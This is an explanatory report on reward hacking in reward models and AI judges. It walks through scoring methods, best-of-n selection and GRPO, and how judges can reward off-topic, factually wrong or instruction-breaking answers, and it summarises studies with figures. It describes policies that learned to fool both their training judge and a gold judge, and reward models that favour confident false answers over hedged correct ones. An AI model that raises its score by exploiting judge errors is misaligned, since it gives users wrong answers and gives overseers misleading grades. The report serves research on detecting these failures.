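# Reward hacking in reward models: how scoring one answer at a time can reward off-topic, wrong or disobedient answers

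## How a reward model or AI judge scores an answer

A language model writes answers to prompts, which are questions or instructions. To improve the answers, developers have to grade many thousands of them, and people are too slow and expensive for that, so developers use a second model. A reward model learns from human preferences and outputs a number for a prompt and one answer. An AI judge is a language model that developers instruct or train to grade answers in words or numbers. Developers then use the grades either to train the first model to produce high-scoring answers or to pick the best of several answers it has already produced. The model being trained is usually called the policy.

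Training on these scores works only as far as the scores are right. A grader can give a high score to an answer that misses the question, states something false or ignores an instruction, and a policy trained on those scores will produce more such answers, which researchers call reward hacking.

### From human comparisons to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT with the standard three-step recipe. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Next, for about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked several of the model's answers from best to worst, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. The last step used no human labels. The policy answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the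 answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to get higher scores.

The contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of four contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, and each pair records which answer the person preferred, though not by how much. To get from pairs to numbers, the team used a rule known as the Bradley–Terry model. Write x for the prompt, y1 and y2 for two answers to it, and r(x, y) for the score. Then

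P(y1 preferred to y2) = sigmoid(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)),

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the first answer scores 2.0 and the second 1.0. The difference is 1.0, and sigmoid(1.0) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a person will prefer the first answer about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%.

Training adjusts the reward model so that these predictions fit what people chose. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is

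loss = −log sigmoid(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

If the person preferred the answer that scored 2.0, the loss is about 0.31. If they preferred the other answer, the loss is about 1.31, and training changes the two scores more. Once the preferred answer scores far higher than the other, training on the pair barely changes their scores.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73%, so a score of 2.0 has no meaning by itself. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point by shifting the scores until the contractors' own answers averaged 0. Both answers in a pair also respond to the same prompt, so the loss never directly compares answers to different prompts.

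### Training on pairs and scoring alone

A standard reward model scores each answer separately, even though it is trained on comparisons between answers. During training, the model runs once on the prompt with the first answer and once on the prompt with the second, and only the loss function compares the two scores. After training, the model takes in one prompt and one answer and outputs one score.

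In single-answer scoring, also called pointwise scoring, the judge grades an answer without receiving any other answer to the same prompt. In side-by-side scoring, the judge receives two or more answers to the same prompt and picks the better one or ranks them (pairwise or listwise scoring).

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained both kinds of model on preference pairs to improve its chat characters in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. One model was trained with the loss given above and scores each answer alone. The other takes in both answers together and outputs a single number for which one is better. Both started from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. The team used the single-answer scores to guide reinforcement learning and used both models to evaluate the results, partly to guard against reward hacking. So a policy can be trained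 on scores given to one answer at a time even when all the human data are comparisons.

The score itself comes from a small addition to an ordinary language model. Such a model turns the text it has processed into a hidden state, a long list of numbers, and its last layer converts that list into probabilities for the next word. To make a reward model, developers remove the last layer and put a linear reward head in its place. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, write the result as

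r(x, y) = Wᵀh(x, y).

Here h(x, y) is the last hidden state for the prompt and answer together, and W is a list of learned weights of the same length. The head multiplies each number in the hidden state by its weight and adds the products.

The prompt is therefore part of the input, so the score can in principle reflect whether an answer fits it. But the head adds everything into one score instead of scoring relevance, truth and obedience separately, so a confident tone or neat formatting can make up for a wrong date if training has given those features enough weight. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as compression, because the score maps very different answers to the same value. A valid proof and a fabricated one may therefore score the same.

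### Judges that grade, choose or rank

An AI judge doesn't need a reward head because it gives its verdict as text. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of judges from the Qwen3 family of open models and published the instructions they used.

Their single-answer judge is given a prompt and one answer and must reply with a whole number from 0 to 9. The first criterion in its instructions is whether the answer does precisely what the prompt asks, followed by helpfulness, accuracy, level of detail and harmlessness. The judge must mark down answers that contain more or less than the prompt asked for. The instructions also warn it about text crafted to win a high score. The team added this warning after policies in early experiments produced such text.

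Whole-number grades are a coarse signal. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test set for reward models, reports that AI judges asked to grade each answer separately, on a scale of 1 to 10, often gave several answers to one prompt the same grade. Liu and colleagues got a finer signal by averaging the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. If the judge gives a 7 a 60% probability and an 8 a 40% probability, the reward is 7.4.

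The side-by-side judge in the same study gets the prompt with two answers, labelled (a) and (b), and must name the better one, with no ties allowed. The team had the judge compare every answer in a group with every other, and set each answer's reward to the share of its rivals that it beat. An answer that beats five of seven rivals gets about 0.71. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size, and training with this judge took roughly six times as long as training with the single-answer judge. *RankBuffer* (2026) describes a schedule that takes less computing, with 14 matches for a group of eight. Each match is judged in both orders to cancel any preference for the first position, so the schedule needs 28 requests to the judge, compared with eight for single-answer scoring.

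A judge can also rank a whole group of answers at once. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) gives the answer in position p a reward of 1 − 2p/(G − 1), where G is the number of answers and the best answer is in position 0. Five answers then receive 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1. A ranking doesn't show whether any of the answers was good enough, so the best of five bad answers gets 1 and the worst of five good ones gets −1.

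The distinction between reward models and AI judges has become less clear. *RightDiff* (2026) separates scalar reward models, which output only a number, from generative reward models, which developers train to write a judgement before giving a verdict. Off-the-shelf language models that developers only prompt to compare two answers are a separate category. Writing a judgement first gives a judge a chance to check the answer against the prompt. Some generative judges still see only one answer at a time, while others compare answers side by side.

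### What happens to the scores

The simplest use of a score is best-of-n, which involves no training. The language model produces n answers to one prompt, the judge scores them, and the program keeps the one with the highest score. This can amplify a judge's mistakes because it selects for extreme scores. If one answer in a hundred has a flaw that makes the judge score it above every sound answer, a single answer has a 1% chance of being flawed. With n = 100, there is about a 63% chance that at least one answer has the flaw, in which case the program keeps a flawed answer.

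GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, changes the policy itself. For each prompt the policy produces a group of answers (eight, in the experiments of Liu and colleagues), and the judge gives each a reward. The algorithm then computes an advantage for every answer:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If four answers receive rewards of 4, 5, 5 and 8, the mean is 5.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5, so the advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. The algorithm makes the words of the fourth answer more probable and the words of the other three less probable, within limits on how much one step can change the policy. If the 8 was a mistake, the update reinforces the mistake and also pushes the policy away from the three sound answers.

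Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a tiny and possibly accidental difference in the judge's scores can affect training as much as a large one. For example, rewards of 5.04, 5.05, 5.05 and 5.08 give the same four advantages as rewards of 4, 5, 5 and 8. GRPO also compares answers only through their scores, so when the judge scores one answer at a time, no step compares two answers directly.

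Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues used the KL penalty, which grows as the policy's word probabilities move away from those of the model it started as. Liu and colleagues left it out by default because they had seen no gain from it.

### Reward hacking and three kinds of error

Writers use "reward hacking" for several different things. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists exploiting a learned reward, exploiting visible test cases, and tampering with the environment in which a program runs. A coding model that writes code to pass the visible tests without solving the problem is an example of the second. This report is about the first, where the fault lies in a model's judgement of an answer rather than in a fixed check. Here, reward hacking means raising the score by exploiting the judge's errors without getting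 better at doing what the prompt asked.

Wang and colleagues express the same idea in symbols, distinguishing the true reward, which captures what the developers want but which nobody can observe directly, from the proxy reward that the judge supplies. Hacking occurs when optimisation shifts the policy towards answers with a high proxy reward and a worse true reward. They also cite a stricter formal definition, which requires the policy's expected true performance to fall. Hacking doesn't require any intention on the policy's part. A single overrated answer is an error by the judge, and it becomes hacking when training or selection makes such answers more common.

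Three kinds of error matter most, and an invented example of each shows how they differ.

- **An off-topic answer.** The prompt asks how to get red wine out of a wool carpet. The answer is a well-written account of how wool carpets are made and why they last. Every sentence is true, and the stain is still there.
- **A false answer.** The prompt asks when the Suez Canal opened. The answer is "The Suez Canal opened in 1879." It is short, on the subject and ten years out.
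- **An answer that breaks an explicit instruction.** The prompt asks for an explanation, in two sentences, of why leaves turn yellow in autumn. The answer is correct and clear, and it runs to three paragraphs.

When Ouyang and colleagues evaluated InstructGPT, they had contractors record separately whether an answer failed at the task, whether it made things up, and whether it met the constraints in the prompt. One answer can have all three errors, but each calls for a different check. To catch the first, a judge has to compare the answer with the question. The second requires knowledge of the world or a source to consult, and the third requires going through the prompt's demands one by one.

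Human preferences don't rule out these errors either, because people's preferences depend on what they are told to value. The InstructGPT contractors prioritized helpfulness to the user when they labelled training data, and prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations. They agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons, so the reward model was trained on labels about which reasonable people often disagreed.

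### Why agreement on ordinary answers is not enough

Developers can check a judge by measuring how often it agrees with people or with a gold judge, a more trusted evaluator that they keep out of the training signal. High agreement is evidence that the judge scores the tested answers well, but training changes the answers the model gives, so the agreement may not hold for the new ones.

Suppose a judge misjudges one in a thousand ordinary answers, so a test on ordinary answers shows 99.9% agreement. If the type of answer it misjudges scores higher than good answers, each round of training makes that type more common, and the policy may eventually produce little else. The same judge, unchanged, would then be wrong on nearly every answer.

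The training data makes this worse. Most of the comparisons used to train InstructGPT's reward model came from policies that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. The data may contain no comparisons for the odd answers that a policy reaches later, and the Bradley–Terry loss then does little to keep their scores down. Wang and colleagues argue more generally that strong optimisation pushes a policy towards answers that were rare in the judge's training data, where superficial signs of quality come to dominate the score. Hong and colleagues tested the effect of unfamiliar material separately from policy training, using another reward model as the gold judge. They scored reward models on new prompts, on answers from language models absent from the training data, and on both together. They concluded that models trained with the plain Bradley–Terry loss tend to fit their training data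 at the expense of unseen prompts and answers.

The most direct evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who used a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold judge. It labelled the training data for the smaller judges and later graded the finished policies, but the policies never trained on its scores. On 738 ordinary examples, a judge that gave its grade directly had an agreement of 87.8 with the gold judge, on a scale where 100 is perfect, and a judge that reasoned in writing first had 89.3. Despite this small difference, every policy trained with a direct judge of any size ended in severe reward hacking by the gold judge's standard, while policies trained with the stronger reasoning judges earned high gold scores. Those high scores should be treated with some suspicion, because the team read the answers and found that the policies had learned to fool the gold judge too.

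## Off-topic answers and scores that neglect the question

A reward model receives both the prompt and the answer, but standard training doesn't guarantee that it will penalize an essay on carpet-making when the prompt is about a wine stain. Training can greatly reduce the usual loss even if the scores depend almost entirely on the answer.

### Three parts of a score

One can write any score as the sum of three parts:

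r(x, y) = a(x) + b(y) + c(x, y).

The part a(x) depends only on the prompt, so it shifts the score of every answer to that prompt by the same amount. The part b(y) depends only on the answer, so it covers length, tone, layout, grammar and anything else a reader could judge without seeing the question. The remainder, c(x, y), is the only part that can reflect whether the answer fits the prompt. To fix the size of each part, a common convention makes c average to zero over the prompts and over the answers. The split is only a way to describe the score, and a reward model does not have a separate component for each part.

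Now take two answers to the same prompt and subtract their scores. The a(x) in one cancels the a(x) in the other:

r(x, y1) − r(x, y2) = [b(y1) − b(y2)] + [c(x, y1) − c(x, y2)].

The Bradley–Terry loss contains only this difference, so the training data carry no information about a(x). Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) also note in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* that adding a constant to every score under one prompt leaves the loss unchanged. The constant doesn't affect GRPO or best-of-n either, since both compare only answers to the same prompt. It matters when someone compares scores across prompts. For example, a developer who keeps every training answer that scores above 3 may partly be selecting prompts with a high a(x). Hong and colleagues explain the limit by saying that each prompt strictly has its own Bradley–Terry model, and that one network stands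 in for all of them.

So only b and c determine which answer wins. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the score consists of b(y) alone, and is 1.0 for a plain but useful tip about stains and 2.0 for a polished essay about how wool carpets are made.

| Prompt | Plain tip on removing stains | Polished essay on carpet-making | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I get red wine out of a wool carpet? | 1.0 | 2.0 | Essay |
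| How are wool carpets made? | 1.0 | 2.0 | Essay |

The essay scores higher both times. That is the right result for the question about carpet-making, so testing only that prompt would not reveal the problem. Adding a(x) doesn't change which answer scores higher. If it adds 5 to both scores in the row about wine, they become 6.0 and 7.0.

Only c(x, y) can change the outcome, and it has to be big enough. If it adds 0.4 when an answer fits the prompt and subtracts 0.4 when it doesn't, the tip gets 1.4 and the essay 1.6 for the wine question, so the off-topic essay wins even though the score takes the prompt into account. With 1.0 in place of 0.4, the tip gets 2.0 and the essay 1.0 for the wine question, while the tip gets 0.0 and the essay 3.0 for the other question, so the right answer wins both times.

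The table also gives a way to measure c without knowing a or b. The tip's lead over the essay for the wine question, minus its lead for the carpet-making question, is unaffected by anything that depends on only the prompt or only the answer. When the score is b(y) alone, both leads are −1, so the result is 0. In the last version, the leads are 1 and −3, so the result is 4.

### How training can leave the question out

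Training would force the model to use the prompt if b(y) could not fit the preference data by itself, but b(y) can often fit much of it. Suppose people preferred the longer answer in 80% of the pairs. A model that gives both answers equal scores has a loss of 0.69 on every pair. If it always scores the longer answer 1.39 higher, it predicts an 80% chance that the longer answer wins, and its average loss falls to 0.50 without using the prompts. Any other style that preferred answers have in common would work the same way.

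A reward model can also keep improving in training without using the prompts. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback) that the possible answers vastly outnumber those in any dataset, so different examples usually contain different pairs of answers. Training lowers the loss by widening the gap between the two answers' scores, and the model can use any feature that distinguishes the answers to do this. It would need the prompt only if the same two answers also appeared under another prompt that reversed the preference, which rarely happens in ordinary datasets.

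A large gap in b(y) also weakens any effect the pair could have on c(x, y), the fit term, because training barely changes the scores once the preferred answer is far ahead. If style alone gives that answer a lead of 3, the update is only about a tenth as strong as it would be with equal scores.

Off-topic answers pose a more basic problem. Suppose the score includes a penalty −w·t(x, y), where t is 1 for an off-topic answer and 0 otherwise, and the model learns w in training. When both answers in a pair are on topic, t is 0 for both, so the difference between their scores doesn't depend on w. Training on any number of such pairs therefore leaves w unchanged. Only pairs in which one answer is off topic and the other isn't can change it.

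Most preference pairs are probably of the uninformative kind, because language models wrote both answers in response to the prompt. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) reports a result consistent with this. Its method predicts the prompt from the answer, and the predictor's accuracy at telling preferred answers from rejected ones stayed near 50%. That would happen if rejected answers were about as closely related to their prompts as preferred ones, but it would also happen if the predictor were poor.

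The argument about w is exact for a score with a separate drift penalty, which real networks don't have. A reward model starts out as a language model that already represents what texts are about, and it may generalise from answers that misread the question slightly to answers that miss it altogether. The algebra therefore shows that training can produce a score that neglects the question, but we need experiments to find out how much this happens in real reward models.

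### Swapping one question for a similar one

*The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early test called Contrast Instructions. Each item contains two prompts that look alike but need different answers, along with the answer people preferred for each. In one example, one prompt asks what RAM stands for in computing and the other asks what ROM stands for. The team took its items from four datasets, covering technical questions, translation, summaries and paraphrases of tweets. They scored the similarity of prompts with a separate model and kept pairs between 0.75 and 0.9, so that the prompts would be close but not equivalent.

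The team then tested whether a reward model scores a prompt's own answer higher than the answer to the similar prompt, and whether it scores an answer higher under its own prompt than under the similar one. Reward models built on LLaMA-7B, an open language model from Meta, passed 53.6% of the first kind of test and 49.4% of the second, where guessing would pass 50%. People passed 82.8% and 81.7%, although these figures come from three of the researchers voting on 100 examples. Training one model on all four datasets together didn't help.

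The check with a fixed answer is harder to interpret because it compares r(x1, y) with r(x2, y), which cancels b(y) but leaves the difference between a(x1) and a(x2). Bradley–Terry training doesn't constrain that difference, so a reward model could fail this check even if it always scored the right answer highest for a given prompt. Shen and colleagues expected a lower result here for a related reason, which is that the loss trains the model to rank answers but not prompts.

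The 53.6% is therefore the more informative figure. A model that scored answers by b(y) alone would be right about 50% of the time, since either answer in an item may have the more attractive style. But so would a model that used the prompt and lacked the knowledge to tell the two answers apart. One item pairs a question about the primary colours in subtractive colour models with the same question about additive ones, and a small model could fail it because it doesn't know colour theory. These were also 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, so their near-random results are little evidence of how accurate current reward models are.

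The team found that the weakness affected the policies trained on the scores. In the version published in 2024, Shen and colleagues trained one policy with a standard reward model and another with a reward model trained further on examples in the Contrast Instructions format. People compared the two policies' answers to 500 questions from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and found the answers from the policy with the more consistent reward model more useful.

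### Taking the question away

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports a more drastic test, which deletes the prompt from the input of reward models that grade solutions to maths problems. These models learn from solutions marked correct or incorrect, not from preference pairs, and their score estimates the probability that a solution is correct. Because the loss applies to one solution at a time, a(x) doesn't cancel, and learning which problems policies tend to get wrong lowers the loss. Any neglect of the question in these models therefore can't come from the Bradley–Terry loss.

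The team sampled 32 solutions to each problem, changed the input in several ways, and measured how far each change moved the score, up or down. Some changes removed the question, replaced it with a different one, or replaced its numbers with random ones. Others left the question intact but cut the first half of the solution's steps, the last half, or everything except the final answer.

Deleting the question generally changed the scores least. Attaching the wrong question changed them more, and altering the numbers changed them most, especially on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Of the edits that removed text, keeping only a solution's final answer affected the scores most.

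Xu and colleagues also used the altered scores for best-of-n, to show whether the changes affect which solution is chosen. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved across four maths benchmarks. Two of the reward models are from the Skywork family and choose among 16 solutions by a 7-billion-parameter maths model. The other two are built on Llama and choose among eight solutions by a much weaker model. An outcome reward model grades a finished solution, while a process reward model grades each step. For process reward models, Xu and colleagues used the grade for the last step as the score.

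| Reward model | No selection | Full input | Question removed | Wrong question | Last half of steps cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork process model, 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 | 64.6 |
| Skywork process model, 7B | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 | 64.5 |
| Llama outcome model, 8B | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 | 32.6 |
| Llama process model, 8B | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 | 29.7 |

The fall from 66.5 to 66.1 is small partly because selection had gained only 2.1 points to begin with. The Llama rows are more informative because selection matters more there. Without the question, the outcome model still achieves 7.4 of its 10.4-point gain. Across the four rows, a reward model that isn't given the question keeps between about 70% and 93% of its benefit.

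The wrong-question column shows that these models do use the question when they have one. A score made of b(y) alone would choose the same solution whatever the question was. But with the wrong question, the results for both Llama models were slightly worse than with no selection.

### When a missing question matters

A reward model won't necessarily do badly without the question, because an answer can restate most of the information in it. For example, a solution might begin, "The train covers 180 km in 3 hours, so its speed is 180 / 3 = 60 km/h." A reader can reconstruct the problem from that sentence and check the arithmetic. A careful human marker would give the solution much the same grade with the question hidden, and that wouldn't mean the marker ignores questions.

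The question matters even less in best-of-n, because all the candidates come from a policy that was given the problem, and nearly all of them address it. They differ mostly in whether the working is sound, which a judge can often tell from the working alone. In the formula, c(x, y) hardly varies among the candidates, and most of the legitimate differences in score come from b(y).

Such a solution becomes a problem when it belongs to a different question. If the prompt gives the distance as 240 km, the working above has no internal errors, but its answer is wrong. A judge has to compare the solution with the question to catch this, so the wrong-question and changed-number tests, in which scores should change, are better tests of neglect than deletion. Xu and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that reward models check for consistency and don't understand the problem. But to catch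 an off-topic answer, a judge mostly needs to check that the solution is consistent with the question, so on this point their evidence is more reassuring than their title suggests. However, they measure the size of each score change and not its direction, so a large change after the numbers are altered doesn't prove that the score fell.

The maths results come from long worked solutions and shouldn't be applied to short answers or open-ended advice. Nobody can grade "1869", for example, without knowing that the question was about the Suez Canal. If a reward model gives such an answer a similar score with and without its question, the score can only reflect style or habit.

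### Separating the prompt-free part

Mao and colleagues tried to measure how much of a preference comes from the answers alone. They divide the gap between two answers' scores into a prompt-free gap, which stays the same whatever the prompt, and a prompt-related gap, which is the remainder. These correspond to the differences in b and c, respectively, since a cancels. On their conference slides, they describe the prompt-free gap as the preference the model would have between the two answers if the prompt were unknown.

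The paper shows that averaging an answer's scores under many prompts is an unreliable way to score the answer independently of the prompt, because scores under different prompts share no common scale. Suppose one answer scores a million under 0.1% of prompts and zero under the rest, while its rival scores zero under those 0.1% and 1 under the rest. The first answer averages 1,000 and the rival 0.999, even though the rival scores higher under 99.9% of prompts.

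The method therefore averages preferences instead of scores. Write Δr(x) for the gap between the two answers under prompt x. The prompt-free gap is the number d for which

average over prompts of sigmoid(Δr(x) − d) = 1/2.

After subtracting d, the model favours neither answer on average. Because the left side of the equation falls steadily as d rises, a program can find d by repeatedly halving an interval, without training another model. In the carpet example with a strong fit term, the tip's score minus the essay's is 1 for the wine question and −3 for the other. With equal weight on the two prompts, d is −1, which matches the tip's style score of 1.0 minus the essay's 2.0. The prompt-related gaps are then +2 and −2, so the prompt favours the tip in the first case and the essay in the second.

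Working with real data requires a further assumption about which prompts to average over and how to weight them. The exact method weights each prompt by how likely it was to produce the two answers. When those probabilities aren't available, the team gives a fixed weight to the true prompt and divides the rest equally among the others. The measured split depends partly on this choice. For example, if the true prompt gets all the weight, the whole gap counts as prompt-free, even where the prompt decided the preference.

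Even without the decomposition, a simple experiment suggested that scores depend more on the answer than on the prompt. Mao and colleagues took answer pairs from two datasets used to train QRM-Llama3-8B, an open reward model that did well on common benchmarks, and replaced each prompt with others drawn at random from the same dataset. The gaps between the model's scores for preferred and rejected answers stayed centred on their original values.

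This result needs the same caution as the one from deleting the maths questions. A clear answer is arguably better than a garbled one under any prompt, even one that neither answer addresses. When both answers fit their own prompt equally well, swapping in a random prompt makes both off topic but may not change the gap in quality between them. The experiment shows that the model could have learned these particular preferences without the prompts, but it didn't test an off-topic answer against an on-topic one.

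Two datasets that the team constructed come closer to showing harm. In one, the preferred answer was longer in 80% of pairs. During ordinary training of a 1-billion-parameter reward model, the prompt-free gap grew quickly for pairs that fitted this pattern and shrank for pairs that broke it, so the model was learning to prefer longer answers as a general rule. For the other, the team copied half of the original examples, added a sentence to each copy's prompt asking for the longest or shortest possible answer, and reversed the preference to match. A model that used the prompt could learn from both versions. The ordinarily trained model instead developed a strong prompt-free preference for the answers that people had originally rejected. It averaged 46.4% accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, compared with 52.0% for a model trained on the original examples alone.

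Those accuracies are close to chance, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in a good reward model. Larger models gave stronger results. The team changed the training so that each step used the pairs with small prompt-free gaps and put off the others. With an 8-billion-parameter model and 300,000 ordinary preference pairs, RewardBench accuracy rose from 72% to 82%. The improvement suggests that plain training had relied too much on the answers, though the benchmark covers chat, safety and reasoning and doesn't isolate off-topic answers. The researchers don't trust the split enough to use the prompt-related part directly as a score.

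### Prompts that change the score when they shouldn't

A recent test found the opposite fault, with scores changing because of a prompt detail that should not have mattered. Demir and colleagues built pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described a person as white or black, or as male or female. They used 1,737 pairs for which their guidelines called for the same answer to both versions, such as a request for cooking instructions. A language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the team scored each answer under both versions with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. They kept only answers with no demographic words to swap, so the answer text was identical under both prompts.

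The same answer scored 0.243 higher on average under the white prompt than under the black one, and 0.236 higher under the male prompt than under the female one. It scored higher under the white prompt in 69.0% of comparisons and under the male prompt in 73.8%. Since b(y) is the same for both prompts, the prompt must have caused the whole difference.

Most of that difference comes from a(x). The team grouped the answers by prompt to find out how much.

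| Scores compared, same answer | Answers written for the white or male prompt | Answers written for the black or female prompt | Constant preference | Own-prompt bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White minus black | +0.331 | +0.153 | about 0.24 | about 0.09 |
| Male minus female | +0.379 | +0.088 | about 0.23 | about 0.15 |

The constant preference is the average of the two columns of differences. It adds the same amount to every answer under a prompt, so it cancels in GRPO and has no effect on the policy. The own-prompt bonus is half the gap between the columns, and it does affect training. An answer scores slightly higher under the version of the prompt that produced it, so the model rewards some form of tailoring to race or gender even when the answer mentions neither. This is the carpet table's measurement applied to real scores. It shows that c(x, y) isn't zero, and here c(x, y) rewards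 a kind of fit that the developers didn't want.

The bonus is small, but it visibly affected training. Before reinforcement learning, answers written for the two groups scored nearly the same under the same prompt, once the team had swapped any demographic words. After ordinary GRPO training, under each group's prompt, the answers written for that group scored higher than the others. AI judges that rated the answers separately also found more stereotypes, more changes in tone and more unrequested remarks about race or gender. Deciding that a prompt should get the same answer for everyone is partly a moral judgement, which the team had an AI model make using guidelines drawn up with experts.

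## Factually wrong answers that score well

An answer can be relevant to its question and still be false, and comparing it with the question won't reveal the error. If the reward model has not learned the facts needed to detect the error, or has learned them only weakly, the score depends on other features that tended to accompany good answers in the training data.

### Two fluent answers, one of them false

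Suppose someone asks when the Suez Canal opened, and a language model writes two answers:

- "I'm not completely sure, but I think the Suez Canal opened in 1869."
- "The Suez Canal opened on 17 November 1879, after twenty years of digging."

The hedged answer is right and the confident one is wrong. Both are short, grammatical and on topic.

| Feature | Hedged answer | Confident answer | Can a judge that doesn't know the date see it? |
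|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses the question | Yes | Yes | Yes, but there is no difference |
| Contradicts itself | No | No | Yes, but there is no difference |
| Admits doubt | Yes | No | Yes |
| Specific details | Year | Day, year, length of the works | Yes |
| Gives the right year | Yes | No | No |

This judge can tell the answers apart only by the hedge and the details, and both usually favour the false one. Suppose, with invented weights, that a reward model has learned to subtract 1.0 for a hedge and add 0.3 for each specific detail. The hedged answer has one detail, so it gets 0.3 − 1.0 = −0.7. The confident, false answer has three, so it gets 0.9. The gap is 1.6, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people will prefer the false answer about 83% of the time.

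Partial knowledge may not change the result. Suppose the judge assigns a probability of q to 1869 and 1 − q to the other year, and adds to each answer's score three times the probability that the answer is true. The hedged answer then gains 3(2q − 1) on its rival, which exceeds 1.6 only when q is above about 0.77. A judge that assigns the correct date a probability of 70% would still score the false answer higher.

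### When the judge doesn't know

Reward models and AI judges lack some facts and can't solve every problem they grade. Training can't teach a reward model to give higher scores to true answers on questions where it has no way to determine what is true.

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), a paper on grading short answers, cites work by Chalamalasetti and Vajjala finding that judges without a reference answer tend to give wrong answers too much credit. This is likely because a judge marks an answer down when it finds a fault, and a fluent false answer has no obvious fault to find.

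A judge can still catch some false answers without knowing the facts. If the confident answer had also said that the digging began in 1859 and took ten years, the judge could have noticed that this contradicts the date of 1879. It can't check a date given alone this way, and an invented book title looks much like a real one to a judge that can't look it up.

### Confidence and detail as signs of quality

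A judge that can't check facts has some reason to prefer confident answers. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that language models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, and unhedged answers 40.2%. If we independently draw one answer of each kind and exactly one is right, these figures imply that it will be the unhedged one about 73% of the time.

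A reward model that learns to favour confidence has picked up a real but weak pattern. About three quarters of the wrong answers carried no hedge. Hedging scored only 0.56 at separating right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Training also erases the pattern, because a policy can drop its hedges without learning anything new. Its wrong answers then sound just like its right ones, and readers lose a warning that was sometimes useful.

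Detail can also help a wrong answer score well. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that more detail can make an answer more helpful and that part of the link between length and reward reflects real content. But a policy can also invent details. The same paper describes an experiment by Leng and colleagues in which reward models gave an otherwise identical answer a higher score when it ended with a higher confidence rating. A policy could therefore raise its score by stating more confidence, even when its answer is wrong.

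In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured how far such habits persist in good reward models. They tested three models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and an older, weaker one built on DeBERTa, a small language model. One of the Skywork models, built on Llama, led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. They took the questions from multiple-choice versions of four benchmarks: GSM8K, MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), PlausibleQA (questions with plausible wrong options) and BigBench (a varied collection of tasks).

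For the test of overconfidence, the team wrote each answer in two ways. One version stated it flatly, and the other opened with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". That gives four kinds of answer, which a judge able to do the task should rank as follows:

correct ≥ correct but hedged ≥ wrong but hedged ≥ wrong.

A hedge should therefore lower the score of a correct answer and raise the score of a wrong one. A judge that can't tell right from wrong must give a confident correct answer and a confident wrong answer the same score, so it can satisfy the whole chain only by ignoring hedges. On ordinary answers, though, such a judge would do better by penalizing hedges.

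The table shows how often each reward model scored a hedged correct answer above a flatly stated wrong one. The last column shows by how many percentage points the hedge lowered accuracy, averaged over the four benchmarks.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BigBench | Cost of the hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 26.5 | 46.3 | 66.8 | 43.0 | 27.1 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 47.1 | 55.6 | 62.8 | 46.7 | 23.1 |
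| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 25.4 | 30.9 | 24.4 | 31.7 | 30.6 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 35.1 | 56.8 | 77.7 | 38.6 | 22.6 |
| DeBERTa | 32.0 | 46.0 | 40.1 | 42.3 | 9.4 |

In 15 of the 20 cases, the unhedged wrong answer won more often than the hedged correct one. The leaderboard's top model chose the correct answer on barely a quarter of the maths questions when that answer was hedged. DeBERTa's smaller drop doesn't show that it is a better model, since it was already close to guessing on these tasks.

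Hedging didn't help wrong answers either. Given two versions of the same wrong answer, the top model preferred the hedged one 0.7% of the time on GSM8K and at most 10% of the time on the other benchmarks.

The team also split the questions by whether a reward model ranked the answers correctly when neither was hedged. If the penalty for hedging depended on whether the model could identify the correct answer, it should shrink on questions the model got wrong. It hardly shrank on GSM8K, where the three Skywork models still preferred the unhedged version of the correct answer at least 99.4% of the time on those questions. The AllenAI model did much better on PlausibleQA, preferring the unhedged version 84.6% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly and 23.5% when it hadn't. So a reward model can learn to favor hedged answers on questions it gets wrong, though this one didn't do so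 consistently on the other benchmarks.

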